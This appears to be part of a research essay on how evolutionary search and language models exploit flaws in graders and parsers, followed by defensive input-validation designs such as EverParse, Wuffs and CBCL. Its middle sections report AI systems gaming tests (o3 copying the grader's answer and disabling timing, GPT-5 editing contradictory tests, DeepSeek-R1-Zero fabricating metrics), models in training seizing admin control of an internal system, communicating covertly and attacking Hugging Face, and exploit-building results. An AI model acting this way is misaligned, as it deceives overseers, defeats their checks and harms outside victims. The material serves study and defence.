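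*Back to Basics* (2018) describes a bug that an evolution strategy found in the Atari game Q*bert. The method makes many copies of a neural network with small random changes, plays the game with each, and averages the best ones, judged only by the game's score. After finishing the first level, the network hopped around seemingly at random, the game failed to move on to the next level, and the score rose to nearly a million. The network could not trigger the bug reliably, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test runs with different starting conditions.

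The collected stories do not show how often evolution finds bugs, because the organisers asked for surprising cases. Search by random variation needs a score that improves along the way. An oversized force or a distant move raises the score immediately, whereas the first thousand of FORCEDENTRY's 70,000 segments would not have raised it on their own. Blind search can therefore realistically find a quirk that works in one step, but it is unlikely to build a computer.

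### Language models and their graders

Language models have an advantage over blind search because they can read a grader's code and look for weaknesses. Some systems combine the two methods. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs for graphics chips. An evolutionary process then kept the fastest versions that passed a correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, lists six models the company tried, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1-preview.

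Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code, but outside analysts could not confirm the gains. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. We cannot tell from a high score alone whether a model recognised the flaw or selection merely kept programs that happened to trigger it. The same uncertainty applies to DeepSeek's smaller prover, which was rewarded whenever the checker accepted a failed Lean proof as valid.

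The evidence of understanding is better for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes o3's behavior on software development and AI research tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. One task asked for a fast kernel. o3 wrote a program that searched the running grader for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. The program also switched off the step that made the grader's timing accurate, so it seemed to take almost no time. o3 answered "no" all ten times it was asked whether this plan matched the user's intention.

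How often o3 reward hacked depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task it occurred in every run. METR suggests that the scoring function was easier to bypass on RE-Bench because the model could see all of it, although the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. The model received no reward for high scores in these tests, so METR believes it learned to cheat during training, when high scores were rewarded.

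Instructions made little difference. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task, with 20 runs per prompt. o3 cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when the prompt also asked it not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended. The increase could be chance. BlueDot published a small replication in which o3 cheated in all ten runs, but in only three out of ten after a warning that cheating would lead to disqualification.

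These rates depend on someone correctly judging which runs were dishonest. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this difficulty by making honest success impossible. They took existing programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the instructions, so that any solution that passed had to cheat. Some altered tests even contradicted each other:

```
assert f(2) == 4
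assert f(2) == 5
```

No single number can pass both tests. But Python lets programmers define how their own objects compare with others, so `f` can return an object that counts as equal to everything. `f` can also count its calls and return 4 the first time and 5 the second. Both tricks use documented features of Python, much as x86CSS uses documented features of stylesheets.

The models had instructions to stop and report faulty tests, not modify them. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when a single expected value was wrong, and 54% when tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. When the tests contradicted each other, Claude models mostly edited them, while OpenAI's models also used special comparisons, call counts and answers tailored to particular tests.

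*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could solve honestly. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. One of the benchmark's categories covers attacks on the parser that reads the model's answer, such as text that confuses the parser or a minimal JSON file that passes a shallow check but leaves out the content.

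In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report three measures of its accuracy. It read the checker's code and saw that the checker only required three numbers and a file with the right name, without verifying that the numbers described a real model. It invented plausible numbers and submitted them with an empty file, and the checker accepted both. A separate grader outside DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reach recalculated the results and detected the fabrication.

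DeepSeek-V3 has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, but its exploit rate was 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards, while V3's relied mainly on worked examples. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and exploits, but acknowledges that the two models' later training differed in other ways.

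An Anthropic study published in November 2025 examined how such rewards affect a model's other behaviour. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks where these methods worked. The model learned to use them and, according to Rogero, became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. The study suggests that rewarding a generator for outputs that merely get past a checker may also train it to work against the checker in other ways. It isn't evidence that models discover quirks, since the researchers supplied them.

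Newer models cheat in more elaborate ways. Rogero, who works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, lists several measurements from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode test. In June, the software company Cursor used a language model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a programming benchmark, and it classified 63% of the successful solutions as coming from looking up a known answer. Looking up an answer doesn't exploit an interpreter quirk, so that figure can't be compared directly with the others.

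The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Rogero cites two groups that found they generally do, though each found exceptions among one company's models, and a third group that found the opposite. How often a model cheats depends on its training as well as its ability, so a low rate may only mean that the model has learned not to use shortcuts it can detect. In Thaman's tests, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

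### Building exploits on request

Many of the tricks that models used against graders took only a few lines of code. In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether language models could do something closer to building a weird machine. He gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw that another Opus 4.5 agent had found in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter (Heelan, 2026, *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*).

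Heelan tested the agents in six scenarios with different protections and goals, such as writing a file or connecting to an outside server. The agents produced more than 40 distinct working exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most solutions took less than an hour. Heelan limited each run to 30 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

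For the hardest task, Heelan removed every function that QuickJS programs could use to reach files or the operating system, and switched on several modern defences and a sandbox. A JavaScript program could still calculate anything, but it had no legitimate way to affect anything outside itself. Heelan told GPT-5.2 to write a particular text to a particular file, and it did so in just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, or about $150 including the other agents running in parallel.

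The agents deliberately turned a single flaw into a set of reusable operations for reading and changing the interpreter's memory, then wrote programs that used those operations. Exploit writers did the same in the 2000s when they treated a memory allocator's copy operation as an instruction. But Heelan points out that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox. The agents' exploits also relied on known gaps in the defences, though they combined those gaps in new ways.

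Heelan urged AI developers and government institutes to test models against harder targets. The security company Irregular has since tested models on real software and hardware, where they must find unknown flaws for themselves. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
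| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether a model can break into a simulated company network and move through it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with no intentionally planted route for an attacker. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results, which AISI published on 1 December:

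| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. The conditions favoured the models because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also notes that the models ran without their usual safeguards against misuse, so the results do not show what the public versions would do.

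AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level in two ways. It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, or it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real systems. Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the first, while the Elite tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed suggest a remaining limit on the second.

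None of these results shows whether a model could build a computer inside a format that isn't meant to compute. Heelan's agents started with a full programming language, so they didn't need to make logic gates from image operations. Breaking into a network also depends more on finding and combining access rights than on unusual forms of computation.

In February 2026, TechSpot quoted Lyra Rebane, who built x86CSS without AI, as doubting that "you can build a project like this with an LLM". Conffab reports that the project took Rebane about a week of focused work and that the emulated processor runs at about 5 Hz, a millionth of the original's speed. Rebane's opinion deserves weight because few people know the task as well, but it was not based on a published test and it predates GPT-6 Astra.

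Heelan argues that a model can make progress by spending more tokens if it can check its own attempts quickly and accurately without human help. The task meets this condition, because a program can run the same instructions on the model's emulator and on a known correct one and compare the results. Such checks would not help with the first step, seeing that stylesheet features such as animations and container queries could serve as a clock. Rebane's published code now shows how to do this, so a model that copied it would show less ability than one that invented a comparable design for another format.

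### Attacks that nobody requested

Readers may object that people told these systems to attack or rewarded them for passing tests. The table shows each system's goal.

| System | Goal or reward | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's algorithm | Different outputs for two signals | Stumbled on a quirk |
| Five-in-a-row network | Winning | Stumbled on a quirk |
| Q*bert network | Game score | Stumbled on a quirk |
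| AI CUDA Engineer | Speed, subject to a correctness check | Stumbled on a quirk or used a known one |
| o3 in METR's tests | Completing tasks with a high score | Used a quirk it had recognised |
| GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench | Following instructions and passing tests | Used features it knew about |
| Anthropic's trained model | Passing programming tests | Used methods it had been shown |
| Heelan's agents | Breaking a stated limit | Built reusable operations from a flaw |
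| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Taking over a network | Built an attack from many steps |

The objection is strongest for deliberate construction, because Heelan and AISI both asked for attacks. Their results show what models can do when asked, but don't establish whether models would choose to do it otherwise. A gatekeeper's designer still has to plan for these abilities, since a gatekeeper is meant to work whatever the generator intends. A person could also ask the generator for an attack.

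Some more recent attacks happened without such a request. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models, while being trained in 2026, spent more than two months exploiting an internal system for managing software. They first used it to exchange messages and coordinate, and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July, then removed the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they reached the internet and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and several other victims.

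The models apparently attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the tests they had been assigned, so the rewards still explain the attack, although nobody had asked for it. Turning a software management system into a message channel is closer to building something out of quirks than fooling a grader is, even though a channel carries information without computing anything.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports further unsanctioned behaviour by the model, which created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The tests put no real systems at risk.

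### Access, feedback and practice

The experiments also show which conditions make quirks easier to exploit. A gatekeeper's designer can control some of these, including access to the checker. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting the models read but not change the tests avoided most of that loss, though they could still return objects that counted as equal to everything.

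Thaman found that simple changes to the environment, such as removing the grader's files from the model's reach, cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing the number of tasks solved. But hiding the grader may work less well against newer models. Rogero cites METR's finding from June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions, which were supposed to be answers, to make the system that processed them reveal a hidden set of tests.

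Zhong and colleagues found that when tests contradicted each other, letting models submit several times and see which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Letting models stop and ask for human help had a larger effect, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A strict prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on larger software projects. A designer can therefore reduce cheating by giving the generator a way to admit failure, but this relies on the generator's cooperation.

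A generator has a further advantage if it can practise on a copy of the checker. Heelan expects models to do best where they can find a working solution offline before using it. Searching inside a real target is harder because one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the attack. Anyone can download published checkers such as Lean and the eBPF verifier and test inputs on them without being noticed. Keeping a checker secret would prevent this, but it would also keep out the independent researchers who found many of the known errors. Limiting the number of submissions gives little protection if the generator has already found an input that works.

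## Parsing first: designs that limit what an input can express

A generator that has practised on a copy of the checker may need only one submission, so it helps to reduce the number of inputs that could work at all. LangSec offers four design rules for this:

1. Define exactly which inputs are valid.
2. Make the input language no more complex than the task requires.
3. Recognize the whole input before acting on any part of it.
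4. Reject invalid input instead of repairing it.

*LANGSEC explained in a few slogans* justifies simple languages with the line "The power that is not there cannot be hijacked."

### Mixing checks with actions

Suppose a payroll program receives this file:

```
payments=3
Ada 20
Ben 30
Cy ?
```

The clerk did not know Cy's amount and typed a question mark. If the program pays each person as it reads their line, it pays Ada and Ben before it finds the mistake. When the clerk corrects the file and sends it again, the program pays Ada and Ben a second time. Momot and colleagues call this mixture of checking and acting "shotgun parsing". A recognizer that read the whole file first would have rejected it before the program paid anyone.

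Repairing the file could be worse. If the program replaces unreadable amounts with 0, and the format uses 0 to mean "everything still owed", Cy receives the full balance. The table applies all seven error types from Momot and colleagues' list to the payroll file, with a real case of each.

| Error | In the payroll file | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing | The program pays Ada before it reads Cy's line | Ruby on Rails did not filter dots, so requests could reach files in other folders |
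| Permissive processing of invalid input | The program turns "?" into 0 | In the Heartbleed flaw, OpenSSL answered requests that were shorter than their stated length |
| Overloaded field | 0 means "everything still owed" | In a protocol for setting clocks, one key number meant "no authentication required" |
| Incomplete specification | The format does not define whether 1.000 is one or a thousand | An old encryption standard did not state when part of a key could travel unencrypted |
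| Differing interpretations | The checker reads 1.000 as one and the bank reads it as a thousand | Android's signature checker and installer found different contents in the same package |
| Non-minimalist input code | The program evaluates amounts as code, so "20+5" works | Elasticsearch accepted search scripts in a general-purpose language |
| Overly complex language | An amount can refer to another line | Movement commands in BMP images made Adobe Reader write outside its memory |

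Momot and colleagues also reviewed the 47 numbered vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from January 2015 to June 2016. They estimate that avoiding these errors would have prevented 35 of them. They attribute 13 of the 35 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to permissive processing, but none to an overly complex language, the error most emphasised in LangSec theory. The review covers only one library, and LangSec advocates classified the flaws, but the results suggest that recognizing input before processing it and rejecting bad input may prevent more flaws than moving to a simpler class of language.

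### Parsers that come with proofs

A hand-written recognizer can easily contain the mistakes it is meant to prevent. A parser generator instead produces the code from a description of the format, and a verified parser generator also proves that the code matches the description. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of EverParse, Microsoft Research's verified generator, for the binary messages that operating systems exchange.

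One of their examples is the header of a TCP packet, the basic unit of much internet traffic. The header has 20 fixed bytes and may continue with options. A field called DataOffset gives the header's total length in units of four bytes. In simplified form, the description is:

```
DataOffset   where 20 <= DataOffset*4 <= SegmentLength
Options      DataOffset*4 - 20 bytes
Data         SegmentLength - DataOffset*4 bytes
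```

If a packet arrived with a DataOffset of 3, the options would be 12 − 20 = −8 bytes long, which becomes 4,294,967,288 in unsigned 32-bit arithmetic. The condition in the first line prevents this. If the programmer forgets it, EverParse cannot prove the subtraction safe and rejects the description.

EverParse translates an accepted description into F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs, and then into C. The proofs establish three main properties:

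- The parser stays within the memory it may use, and its calculations never overflow.
- It accepts every message that fits the description and rejects all others.
- It reads each byte of the message at most once.

Reading each byte only once matters in Hyper-V, Microsoft's system for running several virtual machines on one computer. A virtual machine can share memory with the host computer to avoid copying packets. If the host checked a length and later read it again, a malicious virtual machine could change it in between. With EverParse, the host checks each value and copies it in the same pass.

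Swamy and colleagues replaced handwritten parsers for nearly 100 message types in Hyper-V's network software. Their tool took 82 seconds to verify and generate more than 22,000 lines of C from about 5,000 lines of description. Microsoft allowed the new parsers to use at most 2% more processor cycles per byte than the old ones. The new parsers met this limit and were sometimes slightly faster, because reading each byte once made some copying unnecessary.

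Random testing found no errors in the new parsers. Some of Microsoft's testing tools became less effective because the parsers rejected every malformed packet the tools sent, so none reached the code behind the parsers. But Microsoft has not published its full security reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how many attacks the change has prevented.

Ramananandro reports in *EverParse* that the verified code now checks every network packet passing through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three other parts of Windows networking and the Windows version of eBPF also use EverParse.

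Rechecking the same data in every function also slows large programs. At the 2026 LangSec workshop, Brady and Smith presented a tool that tracks which values a function has changed, so the program needs to recheck only those.

### What the proofs leave to people

EverParse's guarantee depends on the tools that check the proofs and translate the code, and on the C compiler. MITRE warns that errors can still occur where verified code connects to other code, and that even a trivial edit to the generated code voids the guarantee.

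The description can also be wrong. One Hyper-V message contains two lists, and entries in the first specify how many entries in the second belong to them. Swamy and colleagues had to check this with small pieces of ordinary code that keep a running count. EverParse proves that this code uses memory safely but not that it counts correctly.

Descriptions also take a lot of work to write. In *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI*, Ramananandro estimates that those for Hyper-V's network software took about one person-year. A newer system, 3DGen, uses language models to draft descriptions from written standards and existing code, then generates test packets to compare the resulting parser with the old one. Ramananandro's team tried it on 20 network protocols. Even if the two parsers agree, the new description may have copied the old parser's mistakes, so Ramananandro says people must still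 review it.

### PDF, DaeDaLus and Wuffs

PDF is harder to describe than network messages. Galois' *Modern formats, in brief* counts about 60 PDF viewers, and *Parsing and Understanding in a Messy World* (2024) explains that conflicting software has produced many dialects of real formats. Before anyone could generate a correct PDF parser, someone had to establish what counted as a valid PDF.

According to the PDF Association (2023), this became a large part of SafeDocs, a DARPA research programme that ended in 2023. DARPA reports that participants proposed 117 changes to remove ambiguities from the international PDF standard, and that the standards body had approved 88 of them by the time of the report. The PDF Association also produced the Arlington PDF Model, a machine-readable definition of PDF's data objects. These results help all PDF developers, including those who never use a SafeDocs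 parser.

SafeDocs also supported DaeDaLus, a language for describing complicated formats, which Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues presented in *Daedalus* (2024). In Wuffs, an open-source language from Google, the programmer instead writes the decoder directly, and the compiler rejects the code unless it can prove that every array access is in range and no calculation overflows. Wuffs code also cannot open files, use the network or allocate memory.

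| Tool | What the programmer writes | What the tool guarantees | Typical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EverParse | A description of the format | Safe use of memory, and acceptance of exactly the described inputs | Network messages |
| DaeDaLus | A description of the format | Safe use of memory | Complicated documents such as PDFs |
| Wuffs | The decoder | Safe use of memory and arithmetic, and no access to files or the network | Images and compressed data |

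A JBIG2 decoder written in Wuffs could still combine pixels with AND and XOR, but a false page height could not extend those operations into other memory. FORCEDENTRY needed that access, so a memory-safe decoder would have stopped the attack, even without a proof that it followed the JBIG2 standard. The fake payment requests and hidden iPhone permissions involved no memory error, so stopping them requires the programs that read the input to agree on what it means.

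DARPA's *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025) states that the programme greatly improved software's ability to reject malicious data without affecting key functions. It gives no figures for how many harmful or harmless files the new parsers reject.

### An agent language that can grow

The formats described so far have fixed rules, whereas O'Connor's agent language, CBCL, lets agents add new message types while they run. It starts with eight core types, including tell, ask and reply. A set of additions, called a dialect, gives each new type a template that translates it into core messages.

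An agent that receives a dialect installs it only if it passes three checks:

- No template may refer to itself, either directly or through other templates.
- The dialect must declare limits on its resource use. These may not exceed 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and 1,000 milliseconds of checking time.
- The dialect may not redefine any of the eight core message types.

One of O'Connor's examples is a dialect called logistics, which adds a request to track a shipment. An agent that has installed it might receive this message:

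```
(lang logistics
  (track-shipment "PKG-123" :route "A->B"))
```

The agent first parses the whole message and would reject it if a bracket were missing or extra text followed. "lang" marks the message as belonging to a dialect, so the agent looks up logistics and finds the template for track-shipment. It inserts the package number and the route. The message gives no priority, so the template supplies "normal". During expansion, the agent enforces the dialect's declared limits of 16 levels of nesting and 4,096 characters. The result is a core "tell" message addressed to the tracking service. It contains a shipment request with the package number PKG-123, the route from A to B and normal priority, and lists logistics as the subject area.

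The agent does not expand this result again, so a template cannot create a loop. The ban on recursion is a second safeguard. A template could still repeat a long piece of text many times, as the quadratic XML attack does, but the character limit would stop it.

O'Connor proved in Lean that adding dialects never takes CBCL out of the deterministic context-free class. In general, combining two languages from this class can produce one outside it. For example, suppose one dialect's messages consist of some a's followed by equally many b's, and another's consist of some a's followed by twice as many b's. If a stack machine stores a marker for each a, the input it has read by the first b doesn't determine whether it should remove a marker for every b or for every second one. In CBCL, each dialect message starts with the dialect's name, which determines the grammar to use. The proof therefore requires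 every dialect on an agent to have a different name.

The proofs cover a parser that O'Connor extracted from Lean, but not the faster Rust version, which O'Connor tests against it. The Rust version handles a simple message in 386 nanoseconds, so the checks add little delay. Its time limit depends on a clock, so a slow computer could in principle reject a dialect that a fast one accepts. This should be rare, since checking a whole dialect for recursion took less than two microseconds.

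CBCL is at an early stage, with a draft internet standard, a reference implementation and an experimental connection to a messaging network. Because its grammar is simple, the application must do some checks itself, such as whether an invoice's total matches its items or whether a reply belongs to an earlier conversation.

O'Connor states that the guarantee covers only the parser and the template expander, not the tools that agents use or the actions they take. A message that asks a database to delete every customer record can be valid CBCL. O'Connor also argues that CBCL addresses the cause of prompt injection, in which a language model follows text meant as data, because CBCL's parser always distinguishes data from instructions. But a tell message can contain any text in quotation marks, and a language model that receives it may follow instructions in that text even though the parser has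 correctly labelled them as data.

### Structured outputs and tools

Many programs ask language models to answer in a restricted format such as JSON, a text format for structured data. Models can also request a tool, such as a database search, by writing a command for the program to carry out. In *Research Report* (2025), von Hippel and Miyazono argued that securing both features is a LangSec problem. Maitai, a company that hosts language models, told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and 33% involved tools.

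Von Hippel and Miyazono are concerned that developers often write parsers for a model's structured outputs piecemeal and run them inside the main application. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model produce text that exploits a flaw in the parser. Some parsers also repair faulty output. If a program requires a name and an age but the model omits the name, the program may continue with an undefined value. They recommend strict types, so that the parser either returns a complete object or reports an error that the program can send back to the model.

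A program can also prevent invalid output while a language model generates text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program uses an automaton to track the output and exclude any token that would violate the permitted grammar. If the output so far is `{"age":` and the grammar requires a non-negative whole number next, the model can continue with digits but not with a word. The grammar restricts the form of the answer, but the model still determines the number.

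Von Hippel and Miyazono want enforceable policies for tools, such as a rule that a database tool never deletes anything. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can check this for arbitrary code. A designer could instead accept only a small query language without delete commands, or give the tool a read-only account. Von Hippel and Miyazono also suggest running the tool in a sandbox with a temporary copy of the database.

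Their argument is convincing for parsers and for tools with simple policies, but they go too far in calling the security of systems based on language models "inherently" a language-theoretic problem. One attack they list is phishing through an email tool, and a phishing email can be completely well formed.

### Lengths, offsets and the context-free limit

Momot and colleagues recommend that input languages stay within the deterministic context-free class, but many real formats contain length fields, which generally put them outside it. They suggest that ABNF, a notation common in internet standards, can express length fields through its repetition rule. But that rule accepts only fixed numbers written in the grammar, so it cannot use a length read from the message.

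EverParse handles length fields by letting the description of one field depend on the value of another. It can also check offsets, which specify where data begins in a message. Suppose a 100-byte message gives 4,294,967,290 as the offset of a 16-byte table. A program might check that offset + 16 is at most 100, but in 32-bit arithmetic the sum wraps around to 10, so the check passes. EverParse's library function instead checks that the table is no larger than the message and that the offset is at most 100 − 16 = 84, so it rejects the message.

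Swamy and colleagues note that their description language allows arithmetic but not recursion, so it can describe some formats that context-free grammars can't, and vice versa. The most successful deployment of LangSec's approach therefore doesn't follow its best-known limit, that formats should be at most context-free. A better test for a format is whether a recognizer can always give the right answer within a small, known amount of time and memory.

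Zip and PDF files are harder to parse because a parser has to jump between distant parts of the file, and those parts can overlap, as they do in Fifield's zip bombs. At the 2024 LangSec workshop, Tullsen and colleagues presented a language for describing formats that requires each description to state which region of the file each parser may read. Formats can also describe the same data twice. A PDF, for example, states the length of a data stream and also marks its end with a keyword. Bratus warns in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake* that when two descriptions of an object's size conflict, different parts of a system may follow different ones. A recognizer can reject such a file if the standard requires the two descriptions to agree.

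### Old files and canonical forms

People still need to open old files, including faulty ones that existing programs have always accepted. If a type of faulty file is common, Momot and colleagues recommend adding it to the official grammar. Everyone can then see what the program accepts, and reviewers can judge whether the exception is safe.

Another solution is to convert old files. A sandboxed converter reads the file and writes its contents in a strict format, the only one the main program accepts. If a malicious file takes control of the converter, the converter can still only produce output for the strict recognizer to check, but that output could be a valid document with false contents. Conversion also changes the file's bytes, which breaks any digital signature on the original.

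Re-encoding works best when every value has only one valid encoding, known as its canonical form. CBOR, a binary data format similar to JSON, can store the number 3 in one, two, three, five or nine bytes. Its deterministic version allows only the shortest. In *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025), Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues proved that every value in this version has exactly one encoding, and produced verified parsers in C and Rust. These parsers use a fixed amount of stack space however deeply the data is nested, so nested data cannot exhaust the stack as it did in Expat.

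Microsoft Research's *EverParse* expresses the relationship between reading and writing as two equations, which in slightly different notation are:

```
parse(serialize(value)) = value
serialize(parse(bytes)) = bytes,  if the bytes are valid
```

The first equation means that writing a value and reading it back does not change it. The second means that two different valid inputs can never have the same meaning.

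A canonical form also makes it harder for a generator to hide information. If the generator could choose among five encodings of the number 3, each choice could carry a little over two bits without changing the visible value. A gatekeeper that re-encodes every message in canonical form removes this channel, though the generator can still hide information in the values it chooses.

### Valid messages that request harm

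A recognizer cannot prevent harm from a request that the format has to allow. Resource limits do not solve this either. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose transactions can contain programs, charges for every step a program takes. Momot and colleagues recount how a thief still exploited recursion in 2016 to take a large sum from The DAO, an investment fund run by such a program.

The remedy is to limit the authority behind each message. Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, use EverParse to check whether a user may make a particular request. Their system puts the request, the user's role and up to eight access rules into a block of 75 bytes, which EverParse's code accepts only if one of the rules permits the request. In their example, operators may read a policy but only administrators may change it:

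| User's role | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Change the policy | Accepted |
| Operator | Change the policy | Rejected |
| Operator | Read the policy | Accepted |

Two requests to change the policy can be identical even when their senders have different roles, so a recognizer that checks only the message cannot distinguish them. The sender's role comes from the login system, and nothing in the message can alter it. Iammongkol and colleagues cite a real flaw in which a security gateway trusted a request field indicating whether the user had logged in.

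EverParse verifies the code once for all possible rules of this kind, so an administrator can change the rules without a new proof. But the rules can only name exact addresses, not patterns, and verification takes more memory as the number of rules grows. In the experiments, 24 rules required almost 22 GB, and 32 exhausted the available memory.

For AI agents, *DADL* (2026) proposes files that list every web address a set of tools can contact, so that a reviewer can see them all before an agent uses the tools. Tools that contain code are an exception, and the file has to mark them. The list limits where requests can go, but a permitted address may still accept a command to delete data, so the reviewer also has to consider what each service will do.

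Iammongkol and colleagues say they prove only that their system enforces a policy, not that the policy is secure. If the rules let every operator delete patient records, the verified code will correctly accept any operator's request to delete them.
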